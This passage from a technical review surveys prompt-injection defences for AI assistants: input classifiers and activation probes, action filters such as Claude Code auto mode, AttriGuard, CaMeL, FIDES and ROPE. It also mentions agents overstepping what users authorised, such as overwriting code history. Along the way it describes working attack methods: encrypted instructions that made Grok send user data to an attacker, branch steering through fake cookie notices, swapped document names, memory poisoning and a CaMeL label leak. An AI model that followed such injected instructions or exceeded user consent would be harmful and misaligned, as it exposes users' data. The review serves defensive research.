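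Most of this evidence also assumes that the harness can identify which text to trust. Chen, Peng and colleagues explicitly exclude cases where the model must determine this from context, or where it should follow an instruction in the data because that instruction fits the user's request. An assistant faces such a case whenever its owner says "do what this email asks".

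## Filters on what the assistant reads and does

No training method stops every attack, so developers also put filters around the model. An input filter checks an email or web page before the model acts on it, and an action filter checks a tool call before the harness runs it. An input filter has to detect an attack from its text, while an action filter can block a harmful call regardless of what caused it.

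### Filters on what the assistant reads

A text classifier is the input filter that needs the least computation. It is a small model trained on examples of injections and harmless text. It scores each passage, and the harness flags or removes passages that score above a threshold. This takes little time, but the classifier may miss attacks that don't resemble its training examples.

A developer can instead ask a general-purpose language model to find and remove injected instructions, as the defence PromptArmor does. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares PromptArmor with two classifiers, PromptGuard and PIGuard, in the simulated tasks of AgentDojo. The table shows the results with Gemini 2.5 Flash, including those for MELON and AttriGuard, which check actions by running the model a second time.

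| Defence | Tasks completed without attack | Success of standard attacks | Success of adapted attacks | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 16.9% | Not tested | 11 |
| PromptGuard | 40.2% | 9.6% | Not tested | 10 |
| PIGuard | 34.8% | 0.9% | 52.5% | 7 |
| PromptArmor | 54.3% | 0.5% | 29.5% | 21 |
| MELON | 54.3% | 0.3% | 82.0% | 17 |
| AttriGuard | 67.4% | 0.0% | 6.6% | 32 |

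PIGuard stopped nearly all the standard attacks, but the assistant completed far fewer tasks with it. PromptArmor stopped more attacks and let the assistant complete more tasks, but it took longer. One attack that got past PromptArmor presented stealing a company's messages as a routine step after a new colleague joins. He et al. suspect that language models recognize the standard attacks from their training data, which may be why adapted attacks succeed so much more often.

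A probe uses the protected model's own internal activity instead of the text alone. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, built one called AEGIS on the observation that training a model to follow instructions makes its activity for instructions different from its activity for ordinary information. The probe looks for the direction that best separates the two:

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ_I − μ_K)

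- μ_I and μ_K are the model's average activity at one layer for instructions and for information, each stored as a list of numbers.
- Σ describes how the activity varies among instructions. Its inverse, Σ⁻¹, gives less weight to differences in wording, such as "summarize" and "TL;DR".
- w is the resulting list of weights. Multiplying it by the activity for a new text, number by number, and adding the results gives the text's score.

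The team sets the threshold at each layer using harmless texts, so that no more than a chosen share of them, β, scores above it. AEGIS can then let the layers vote. If L layers vote and a share q of them must agree, the chance of a false alarm is at most:

exp(−2L(q − β)²)

With 20 layers, a majority vote and β = 10%, this limit is about 0.17%. The formula assumes that the layers err almost independently, which is doubtful because each layer works on the previous layer's output. In the team's tests, AEGIS raised false alarms on less than 1% of ordinary inputs, but these came from language tasks such as spam detection and grammar correction, not from an assistant's mail. A probe that detects instructions may also flag a legitimate request from the user's boss.

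Only someone with access to a model's internals can build such a probe. Anthropic also calls its input filter a "probe", but doesn't say in its description whether the filter uses internal activity.

### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate filter raises mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose 1 document in 100,000 is malicious, and a filter catches 99% of malicious documents but also flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Among 10 million documents, the filter would catch 99 of the 100 malicious ones but also flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 1% of its alarms would be correct.

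An assistant that reads 200 documents a day would get a false alarm every five days and a malicious document about every 500 days. For half of the alarms to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only about 1 harmless document in 100,000. A rate of "less than 1%" is therefore not good enough if each alarm interrupts the user.

Laboratory tests hide this problem because they contain so many attacks. For example, 98% of the alarms raised by the attention-based detector for altered recordings were correct. That figure would fall sharply among ordinary recordings, few of which are altered, even if the detector worked just as well.

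The right response to an alarm therefore depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Deleting a passage can remove information the user needs, and asking the user about every alarm teaches them to ignore the questions. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the input filter leaves the flagged text in place and adds a warning to the context that tells the model to treat the text with suspicion and return to the user's request. A false alarm then does little harm, but after a correct one the model still reads the attack and may obey it.

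### Filters on what the assistant does

An action filter can check whether a call serves the user's task. Auto mode, a setting in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, does this with a separate language model in place of a person approving each action. This model was Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described the system.

The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls or the agent's own explanations. A web page therefore can't give the checking model instructions directly, and a hijacked agent can't argue to it that a dangerous action is safe. Suppose a file contains instructions to send the user's passwords to an outside address, and the agent tries to follow them. The checking model can block the call without seeing the file, because the user didn't ask for the passwords to be sent.

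The check has two stages. The model first decides quickly whether to block the action, with instructions to block if in doubt. If its first answer is to block, it reviews the same evidence again and reasons before making a final decision. Some low-risk actions, such as reading files, skip the check.

Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. The quick stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of the real calls and missed 1.8% of the artificial attempts. Using both stages reduced wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised missed attempts to 5.7%. When the filter blocks a call, the agent can try another way to do the task, but after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it must stop and ask the user.

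An action filter can also catch harmful actions that no attacker caused. Auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checking model detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, it could treat a request to "clean up" proposed code as permission to overwrite the code's history.

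Withholding tool results also limits what the filter can check. If an agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the filter can't check whether the agent looked it up or invented it. In the refund dispute that Zhang, Bertran and colleagues studied, such a filter could confirm that the user wanted a refund but not that $899.99 was the correct amount. Giving the filter the order record would solve this but would also expose it to text from outsiders.

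### Testing what caused a call

AttriGuard, published in March 2026, asks whether the model would still make a call if the untrusted content had less power to direct it. He and colleagues define this power, the "control effect", as:

CE(c) = log p(c) − log p₀(c)

Here p(c) is the probability that the model makes call c with the original content, and p₀(c) is the probability when the content can supply information but can't steer the model. A large difference suggests that the content caused the call. Commercial models generally don't reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard estimates the difference by running the model again:

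1. The model reads the original content and proposes a tool call.
2. Another language model rewrites the content. It turns structured data that resembles a tool call into plain sentences, and turns commands into reports. "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should be sent."
3. The assistant's model runs again with the same request and the same earlier actions, but with the rewritten content.
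4. AttriGuard compares the calls. It blocks the original call if the second run doesn't use the same tool, and allows it if the tool and its inputs match. If only the inputs differ, another language model judges whether the call fits the user's task.
5. The harness runs the calls that pass. For a blocked call, the model receives an empty result and a warning.

Suppose the user asks for a summary of an email that contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. In AttriGuard's second run, the model reads only that the email mentions forwarding the inbox. If it then writes the summary without trying to forward anything, AttriGuard blocks the forwarding call from the first run.

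AttriGuard keeps the earlier actions the same because two runs of a model can diverge for harmless reasons. It also uses the rewritten content only for checking. In a test with GPT-4.1-mini, the agent completed 70.6% of its tasks under this design and 61.8% when it worked directly from the rewritten content. No attacks succeeded in either version. When the rewriting changed only structured data and left commands alone, 12.2% of attacks succeeded.

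None of the four standard attacks worked against AttriGuard on Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama-3.3-70B. Gemini completed more tasks than it did without a defence, perhaps because AttriGuard also prompts the model to make independent tool calls together. Llama completed fewer, 54.3% instead of 59.8%. Its loss was largest on travel tasks, which sometimes needed 18 calls, any of which AttriGuard could wrongly flag. AttriGuard also made tasks take about three times as long.

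The adapted attacks came from a search program that had a description of each defence and details of its decisions. The program had 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. Against AttriGuard, it succeeded in 6.6% of cases on Gemini and 9.8% on Llama. AttriGuard used a stronger form of rewriting in these tests, which also weakened any reasons the text gave for an action. Allowing 500 attempts did not raise the success rate on Gemini. Some attacks included instructions for the rewriting model to leave their text unchanged, but these didn't work.

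MELON also runs the model twice but did much worse, because an attack can be written to recognize the summary request MELON uses in the second run. AttriGuard keeps the real request, which removes that clue.

All the successful attacks on AttriGuard aimed to get the agent to visit a particular website. The attacker only had to mention that more information was available there, which made a visit seem a reasonable part of the user's task. The 6.6% success rate represents only four of 61 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 16%. AttriGuard's developers also designed the attacks themselves, and outsiders might find better ones.

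AttriGuard isn't designed to stop attacks that change only what the assistant writes, such as a misleading summary. It also excludes cases where the user lets the content decide what to do, such as "complete the to-do list in this file". False facts are probably another weakness, because the rewriting is supposed to preserve facts. If an email misstates the amount of a refund, the assistant may pay the wrong amount in both runs, and AttriGuard would allow the payment.

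*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar test but tries to finish the task instead of just blocking the call. When new content arrives, the software reruns the model with different combinations of the user's request and cleaned or original content. It combines the results from several steps, because an injection may not take effect immediately. If the content seems to have caused an action, the software removes the instructions from the content, keeps the relevant facts and has the model revise the action. No standard AgentDojo attack succeeded, and the agents completed 76.1% of the users' tasks while under attack. The false alarm rate was 2.1% to 5.2%, which would mean many unnecessary corrections in everyday use.

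### Anthropic's results with filters on and off

The September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 shows how much Anthropic's filters helped. Each cell in the table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, first without filters and then with them. The coding and screen tests used only the input filter, while the browser test used auto mode, which combines the input and action filters. All the models reasoned before answering.

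| Test | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier Shade | 9.26% → 2.05% | 9.70% → 2.42% | 2.68% → 0.39% | 0.30% → 0.09% |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 56.87% → 12.80% | 86.87% → 34.09% | 90.93% → 18.21% | 19.47% → 15.76% |
| Operating a screen, Shade | 0.07% → 0.07% | 2.50% → 1.93% | 0.18% → 0.18% | 2.25% → 1.46% |
| Browser, professional testers | 2.64% → 0% | 6.04% → 0.09% | 2.09% → 0% | 0.28% → 0% |

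The stronger version of Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. The input filter stopped more than three-quarters of the attacks that had worked on Fable 5.1, but Shade still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios, down from 38. The filter would therefore help much more against a criminal who sends one email than against one who can keep trying.

The filter also helped some models more than others. Sonnet 5 was the most resistant without it but improved only slightly, so Fable 5.1 did best with the filter on. Fable 5.1's 12.80% is weak evidence of its own resistance, because the hacking filter passes many of these requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic is working on how its filters interact.

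The input filter made little difference in the screen tests. A February 2026 system card also showed a limited benefit from safeguards in this kind of test. With 200 attempts, the attack success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them, according to VentureBeat.

Auto mode's result in the browser looks much better, with no successful attacks on Fable 5.1 in 110 scenarios, but the test was weaker. The testers had developed their attacks against the older Opus 4.7 and couldn't revise them after seeing what auto mode blocked, whereas the stronger Shade had at least trained on the same coding scenarios it later attacked. The browser testers also switched on both filters at once, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

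### The encrypted attack on Grok

An input filter can check only the text it receives, so an attacker can evade it by hiding instructions in a form that becomes readable later. Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (August 2026) described such an attack on xAI's assistant, Grok. The attacker puts encrypted instructions on a web page, along with the key and a request to decrypt them. A filter that scans the page finds a meaningless string of characters in place of the harmful instructions.

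When a user asked Grok to summarize such a page, Grok ran a program to decrypt the text. The attacker's instructions then appeared as the output of Grok's own program. Adversa AI thinks this made Grok trust them more than text from a web page. Grok put the user's name, approximate location, subscription level and messages from the conversation into a web address and opened it without asking the user for confirmation, which sent the data to the attacker.

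Unlike Base64, strong encryption is unreadable to any model or filter that can't run the decryption, even one that has the key.

Adversa AI told xAI about the attack on June 3 and could still reproduce it on August 19. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) also reported that the attack still worked. Adversa AI published no success rate, so the attack's reliability is unclear.

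An input filter could catch the instructions if it also checked the output of programs the assistant runs, since the instructions are ordinary text by then. Anthropic's input filter checks such output. An action filter could block the unexpected web address regardless of how the instructions arrived. However, the attacker had disguised the user's data as a "decryption key" in that address, so a filter would have to identify what the value contained. Adversa AI, which sells a security product for agents, recommends watching for an assistant that reads untrusted content, then runs code, then contacts a new address. It advises against automatically blocking encrypted text, but recommends reviewing it when it comes with decryption instructions.

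### When both filters fail

Using two filters helps most when they miss different attacks:

P(both miss) = P(input filter misses) × P(action filter misses, given that the input filter missed)

Adding a second filter helps less if it tends to miss the same attacks as the first. Suppose an input filter misses 10% of attacks and an action filter misses 6%. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.6% of attacks get past both. But the attacks that pass the input filter may be the ones that look most like ordinary work. If the action filter misses half of those, 5% of attacks get past both.

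Anthropic withholds tool results from the action filter, so text that misleads the assistant can't directly mislead the filter too. This makes it less likely that both fail together. Still, *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that an attack on Claude Code, published by Johann Rehberger in August 2026, worked in three of five runs with Opus 5 in auto mode, although a test commissioned by Anthropic had found a 0.00% attack success rate across 72 other scenarios. Each step in the attack looked reasonable by itself.

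Both filters can also fail because they trust the user's messages. Anthropic's input filter scans tool results, and its action filter uses the user's messages to decide what the user has authorized. Text from a "Summarize with AI" button arrives as the user's message, so the input filter may miss it and the action filter may treat it as authorization.

A similar problem arises in Anthropic's auto mode when one agent gives work to another. The second agent receives its instructions as if they came from the user, so anything the first agent asks for looks authorized. Auto mode checks the assignment before the first agent hands it over, while the user's original request is still available for comparison. It checks the second agent's actions again when the work comes back, in case something that agent read has hijacked it.

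## Designs that stop untrusted content from choosing actions

Training and filters depend on a model recognizing an attack. Another approach is to assume that the model will sometimes be fooled and design the surrounding software to limit the harm. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) compares this with an operating system, which treats ordinary programs as untrusted and checks their requests against rules they can't change. An assistant's harness can check tool calls the same way, and its rules should hold whichever model it runs.

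Writing those rules is harder for an assistant than for a phone app. An app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, but an assistant's needs change with every request. A ban on sending email would stop many thefts, but it would also stop the assistant from answering mail. Most of the designs below therefore allow or block an action based on where the instruction, or the data in it, came from.

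### Two models instead of one

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting the assistant's work between two models. A privileged model plans the task and can use tools, but reads only trusted text, mainly the user's request. A quarantined model reads emails and web pages but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes data between them.

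Suppose the user asks for a summary of their latest email:

1. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email and store it under the name VAR1.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1.
3. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2.
4. The privileged model tells the controller to show VAR2 to the user.

The privileged model sees only the names VAR1 and VAR2. If the email contains an order to delete the inbox, the quarantined model may be fooled, but it cannot delete anything. The controller hides the summary from the privileged model too, because a fooled model could copy the attacker's order into it. Willison allows an exception when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed list of categories, because the controller can check that the answer is on the list before passing it on.

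Willison called this solution "pretty bad", because it makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use. A single careless feature that passed untrusted text to the privileged model would also undo the protection. Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out a weakness he had missed.

### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind described this weakness in 2025 and designed CaMeL to fix it. In their main example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting, and adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes (explained in Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*).

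CaMeL's privileged model turns this request into a short program before anything has read the notes. It uses a restricted version of the programming language Python. In simplified form, the program looks like this:

```
notes    = find_latest_meeting_notes()
address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
title    = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
document = fetch_file(title)
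send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program one line at a time. The quarantined model answers the two questions, and the interpreter can require an answer to be of a certain type, such as an email address.

Suppose the notes contain an attacker's instruction to forward the user's whole inbox to a stranger. The attack fails because only the quarantined model reads the instruction, and no line of the program opens the inbox. As *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) explains, an injection can't add a call to a fixed plan; it can only make an answer wrong.

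The weakness in the two-model pattern is that an attacker can exploit it with a false fact instead of an order. If the attacker replaces Bob's address in the notes with their own, the program runs exactly as written and sends them the document.

To stop this, CaMeL attaches labels, called capabilities, to each value. They record where the value came from and who may read it:

| Value | Where it came from | Who may read it |
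|---|---|---|
| notes | A file that other people can edit | People with access to the notes |
| address | The notes | People with access to the notes |
| title | The notes | People with access to the notes |
| document | The user's files, chosen by title | People with access to the document |

Before sending the email, the interpreter checks these labels against a policy. The policy might allow the email only if the user already trusts the address. The attacker's address fails this check, so the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user to approve it.

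The protection depends on what the policy checks. Suppose an attacker leaves Bob's address unchanged but replaces the document's name with the name of a salary list. A policy that checks only the address would let the assistant send Bob the list. To prevent this, the policy would also have to check that Bob is allowed to read the document.

Labels can't show whether an address is genuine. Bob's real address also comes from the notes, so if he isn't a known contact, the user gets the same question about his address as about the attacker's. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that someone has to write and maintain the policies, and that users who face too many questions may approve everything. *CaMeLoT* (2026) points out another limitation, which is that the policies check each step by itself.

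The design does have a privacy benefit. Extracting an address is easier than planning, so a small quarantined model on the user's computer could extract it. The company that runs the larger planning model would then never see the user's mail.

### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) reports that an undefended agent using GPT-4o completed an average of 84% of its tasks in AgentDojo's four simulated settings. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports a 67% completion rate for CaMeL on the same benchmark.

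A later test, reported in *SecureClaw* (2026), was less favorable to CaMeL. None of the 629 attacks succeeded against it, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks (30%). SecureClaw, a competing design that keeps the usual loop of model and tool calls, completed 59. The test required adapting CaMeL's published code, which may have caused some of its failures. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), which credits CaMeL with "comparable task performance".

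These figures come from different tests, so they give only a rough idea of how much CaMeL hampers an assistant. In a more direct comparison, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of AgentDojo banking tasks it completed. These checks stop the forged address, so leaving them off to make the assistant more useful would remove that protection.

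### A small lattice of labels

CaMeL's labels are a form of information-flow control, which computer scientists have studied since the 1970s. The simplest version gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label is "untrusted" if an outsider could have influenced the data, and the confidentiality label is "secret" if only some people may read it. This gives four combinations:

| | Public | Secret |
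|---|---|---|
| Trusted | The user's request | A search of the company's database |
| Untrusted | A web page | A stranger's email to the user |

When software combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. This operation is called a join and written ⊔:

(trusted, secret) ⊔ (untrusted, public) = (untrusted, secret)

A report based on the company's secret database and an untrusted web page is both secret and untrusted. A set of labels that can be ordered by strictness and joined like this is called a lattice.

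A confidentiality label can also list the permitted readers. The join then keeps only people who may read both pieces of data:

{Ana, Bob, Carol} ⊔ {Bob, Carol, Dan} = {Bob, Carol}

Costa and colleagues use these labels in two basic rules. An assistant may take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if everything that led to it is trusted. It may send data only to places where everyone who can read it is on the data's list of permitted readers.

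These rules work badly with an ordinary assistant because its model reads everything as one string. Nobody can tell which parts affected the output, so the output has to take the join of all the labels. After the assistant reads one stranger's email, every action it proposes is untrusted. When Costa and colleagues enforced their rules on an ordinary agent, the share of tasks it completed in AgentDojo's Slack workspace fell from 93.3% to 20.0%.

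### FIDES

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft designed FIDES to avoid most of this loss. Like CaMeL, it keeps untrusted data out of the planning model's context, but it hides data only if showing it would make the context's label stricter. When the assistant fetches an email, for example, the model might see the date but only a variable name in place of the body.

FIDES also plans one step at a time instead of writing the whole program first. Suppose the user asks it to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add the meeting to the calendar:

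1. The planning model fetches the emails, and the harness hides their contents.
2. The planning model has a quarantined model check for a meeting request and answer only yes or no.
3. The planning model looks at the answer.
4. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the meeting's details into a hidden variable.
5. The planning model creates the event, using that variable for the details.

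An attacker can still cause a false "yes" or put the wrong time in the calendar. But a yes or no is too short to contain an instruction to forward the inbox. FIDES can include the type of answer in the label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no but reject untrusted text.

The table shows results with GPT-4o. The attack counts leave out cases that Costa and colleagues decided AgentDojo had wrongly counted as successes. The other columns show the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

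| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with policies | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no policies | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with policies | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

With policies on, FIDES completed 50% of tasks on average, compared with 42% for the ordinary agent. Its lead grew to 16 percentage points with o1, an early reasoning model, because o1 was better at working with hidden variables. Today's models are much stronger, so they may fail fewer tasks.

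In this test, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A real developer doesn't know where attackers will put their text and would have to mark more fields as untrusted, which would block more tasks. The tested version also left out the restrictions on answer types, so the results don't show how well those restrictions work.

### ROPE

Hiding data from the model can cause new mistakes. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested PFI, a design that masks outside content. The request was to send Alice Miller the user's SSH keys, which are used to log in to other computers. Her address was in the inbox, but the model couldn't see it, so it made one up and sent the keys there, even though no attacker was involved.

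ROPE, published in August 2026, lets the model read everything and choose its own steps. It checks only the sensitive details of actions that change something or send data out, such as who receives a payment. It can accept a value from three kinds of source:

- the user's request or account identity
- content from an authenticated sender whom the user named in the request
- the user's own records, such as the order numbers in a shop's order history

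Before the task starts, a language model called the router reads the request and decides which sources are acceptable for each detail. It never reads outside content, so an attacker can't influence its choice. As the assistant works, ordinary software keeps track of the text from each acceptable source. It blocks an action if a checked value doesn't appear in that text on its own, rather than as part of a longer value, so a trusted message that mentions notevil.com doesn't authorize a visit to evil.com.

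In the example with Bob, ROPE would reject any address that appeared only in the meeting notes, because anyone with access to the notes could have written it. It would accept an address that the user typed. It would also accept one from Bob's emails if the user told the assistant to look there and the mail system had verified that the emails came from Bob.

Ma and colleagues tested ROPE on 60 tasks from *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark in which assistants often have to change their plans as they go. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, the assistant completed 46.7% of tasks and 49.6% of attacks succeeded. ROPE cut attack success to 0.3%, and the assistant still completed 36.7% of tasks. It completed 15.0% with PFI and none with CaMeL.

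ROPE also did well against an adaptive attacker that revised its injections over six rounds. Rewording an injection can change what the model tries to do, but it can't change which addresses are acceptable. The attacker had more success against DRIFT, which compares the assistant's actions with a plan based on the request. With the Qwen3-235B model, the attack success rate against DRIFT rose from 7.1% to 28.5%.

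Much of ROPE's usefulness comes from the router, which in these tests was Claude Opus 4.8, a far stronger model than the assistants it protected. With Gemini 3 Flash as the router, attack success rose to 5.8% because the router relaxed too many rules. A developer can forbid the router to relax any default rules. This stopped every attack in the test, but the assistant then completed only 15% to 18% of tasks with the cheaper routers.

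### Assistants that operate a screen

Planning in advance is harder for an assistant that clicks and types on a screen. The program for sending Bob's document needs only a few tools with predictable results, but a website may open with a cookie notice, a login page or an advertisement.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model prepare for these possibilities before the system read the screen. The resulting program queries a quarantined vision model about the screen, compares the answer with an expected situation, and follows the matching branch. On average, these programs had 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo. About half of the steps were fallbacks that a given run never used.

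On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, this design kept up to 57% of the performance of the best ordinary assistants. A task counted as completed if at least one of several attempts succeeded, which is generous because a user wouldn't always know which attempt to keep. The design improved the performance of some small open models by up to 19%.

An attacker can't add steps to such a program but can influence which branch it follows. Foerster and colleagues call this "branch steering". In one attack, an advertisement contained a fake cookie notice. The program already had a step for closing cookie notices, so the assistant clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's website.

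Policies on data help little here. A policy can check an email's recipient, but a click is only a position on the screen, and the same click might close a notice or delete a file. The researchers therefore tried comparing the screenshot with the page's source code, and asking a second vision model to confirm what was on the screen. They also built an attack against each check. The first attack used a fake notice that was also in the source code, so the comparison didn't necessarily reveal it. The second altered an advertisement's pixels so that the first vision model would give an answer that looked plausible to the second model.

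### When the next step depends on what the assistant reads

A program written in advance doesn't suit a request such as "do what John's email says", because the planning model has no access to the email's text. Even FIDES's yes-or-no questions help only if the planning model can choose useful ones without that text.

How much this problem matters depends on what people ask the assistant to do. Costa and colleagues found that the right steps depended on what the assistant read in about 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks but 43% of its banking and Slack tasks. *AgentDyn* contains many more open-ended tasks, and nearly all the defences that had near-perfect results on earlier benchmarks struggled with them.

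ROPE can follow John's instructions because it doesn't fix the steps in advance, but it still needs an acceptable source for each sensitive value. In one test without an attack, the user asked the assistant to download and pay an electricity bill. The payee's account number appeared only in the bill, so ROPE blocked the payment. It would have blocked an attacker's account number for the same reason. In tests without attacks, ROPE blocked at least one action in 96 of the failed tasks, and 83 of those were cases like the electricity bill.

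Ma and colleagues suggest that companies could sign such documents electronically, so software could verify who wrote them. ROPE could then accept the account number from a bill signed by the electricity company the user named. Until companies do this, someone has to check the number, because nothing in the bill can prove that it is genuine.

Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026), in *Environment Steering*, try to help the model finish more tasks by telling it why the harness blocked an action. In their example, the user asks the assistant to reorder a shirt. At checkout, the assistant opens an email to get a verification code and finds an advertisement with instructions to buy diet pills. A rule requires every product in the cart to come from the user's order history, so the harness blocks the pills. It then tells the model which rule it broke and where to find an acceptable product,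 and the model tries again.

No attack succeeded against this system on AgentDyn, and the assistant completed more tasks than without a defence. Across four benchmarks, attack success rates fell from 30–74% to 0.2–14%. However, the researchers used a language model to write rules for each task and checked the candidate rules by hand. Users won't do that for every request, so the results are better evidence of what good rules can achieve than of how an assistant would get them.

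### How labels spread

Labels that only ever become stricter eventually leave an assistant unable to do much, a problem known as label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, studied how far a better arrangement of agents could prevent it. In their simulation, several agents share a task, and an agent that receives sensitive data keeps the sensitive label from then on. They measured the spread as:

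loss = sensitive tool calls / all tool calls

A call counts as sensitive if it brings in sensitive data or if the agent making it already has the sensitive label. The researchers simulated more than 9,000 tasks and compared each arrangement with an ideal one in which agents that needed each other's results could always communicate directly. With five agents and 4 of 20 calls sensitive, the loss was about five percentage points higher than in the ideal arrangement when all messages went through a central agent, and about three points higher when the agents formed a ring.

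Labels spread less when more agents could communicate directly, because fewer agents had to pass on data they didn't need. The correlation between the share of possible connections in use and the loss was −0.96, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Using more agents also helped but created more connections to monitor. Connecting every agent to every other takes 10 connections for 5 agents and 190 for 20. Another improvement, with less overhead, was to give all the sensitive tools to a few agents, such as one that handles only banking.

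No arrangement could stop the spread completely, because the simulation had no way to remove a label. It also used no language model and didn't measure how many tasks a policy would block. The study is therefore more useful for choosing between arrangements than for predicting how well a real assistant would work.

Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need declassification, a controlled way to relax labels. FIDES does this when it lets a policy accept a yes-or-no answer from untrusted text. Costa and colleagues mention that a system could also mark a document as trusted after a filter finds no injection, but any attack the filter missed would then count as trusted. Garby and colleagues require programmers to write each exception as an explicit step, so a reviewer can find and question it.

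### Influence that labels miss

Labels can also spread too little. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways outside content can affect an action without leaving an obvious trail. A model may reword the content so thoroughly that none of its original phrases remain. The content may change which tool the model chooses without appearing in the tool call. Or the assistant may save the content in memory and use it days later, after the software has discarded the label.

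Their system, NeuroTaint, looks for such influence in the record of a finished task. It compares the meaning of texts, tracks what went into memory, and tests whether the model would still have made a call if the suspicious content had been replaced with something neutral. On 400 scenarios based on 20 agent frameworks, NeuroTaint had an F1 score of 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES. F1 combines the share of alarms that were correct (92.1% for NeuroTaint) with the share of real cases found (93.5%).

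Cai and colleagues built the benchmark around the kinds of influence that NeuroTaint was designed to find, so the result doesn't mean that FIDES would let nearly half of attacks through. They also say that FIDES misses a case where a search result makes the model choose a different tool. In Costa and colleagues' published design, the harness would hide such a result or label the model's next call as untrusted, so the comparison may not have used all of FIDES's protections. NeuroTaint works after the agent has acted, so it can help an investigator but can't stop a payment.

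An assistant that saves a stranger's sentence to memory without its label will later treat the sentence as trusted, which is how the poisoned memories in OpenClaw worked. A harness can prevent this by storing the label with the sentence.

CaMeL has a different gap, which Garby and colleagues demonstrate with a few lines of code. A simplified version is:

```
rich  = True
check = True
if balance > 10000: check = False
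if check: rich = False
if rich: send_email(to=outsider, body="Hello")
```

The email goes out only if the balance is above 10,000, so its arrival reveals that secret. CaMeL should block it, but CaMeL makes a variable's label stricter only when a line that changes the variable actually runs. When the balance is high, the program skips the line that changes "rich", so "rich" keeps its public label and the email passes the check. This isn't an easy attack, because a stranger's email can't add these lines to CaMeL's program, but it shows that CaMeL's labels don't guarantee secrecy for every program its planning model might write.

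Tallam and Miller give a simpler example. If a program reads a secret number and visits a website that many times, the site's owner can learn the number by counting the visits. Costa and colleagues deliberately exclude such leaks from FIDES's guarantee. To prevent them all, FIDES would have to block almost every publicly visible action after the assistant had read anything secret.

### False content in an answer

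None of these designs makes an assistant's answers reliable. The quarantined model still reads the attacker's text, so an email can cause it to write a false summary or, as Costa and colleagues note, an empty one. The harness then shows the summary to the user without breaking any rule.

Of the 51 attacks that got past ROPE across all of Ma and colleagues' tests with standard attacks, 23 only made the assistant recommend a certain hotel in its reply. Another 21 put the attacker's content into something the user had asked for. In one case, the user asked the assistant to send Alice a summary of an article, and the assistant also sent her a phishing link from the article. ROPE allowed this because Alice was the right recipient and ROPE doesn't check the wording of messages.

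A policy can protect a fact if a reliable record of it exists. In the refund dispute studied by Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, a rule could require the amount to come from the platform's order record, which would rule out the buyer's higher figure. There is no such record to check a summary of someone's opinions or a hotel review against.

Tallam and Miller suggest scanning answers for suspicious links and instructions before the user sees them. Like other filters, this will miss some attacks. A false answer can also lead to a harmful action that the harness would otherwise have blocked. If the user reads a false new address for Bob in a summary and asks the assistant to write to it, the address becomes part of the user's request, which CaMeL, FIDES and ROPE all trust.

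## Permissions, isolation and user approval

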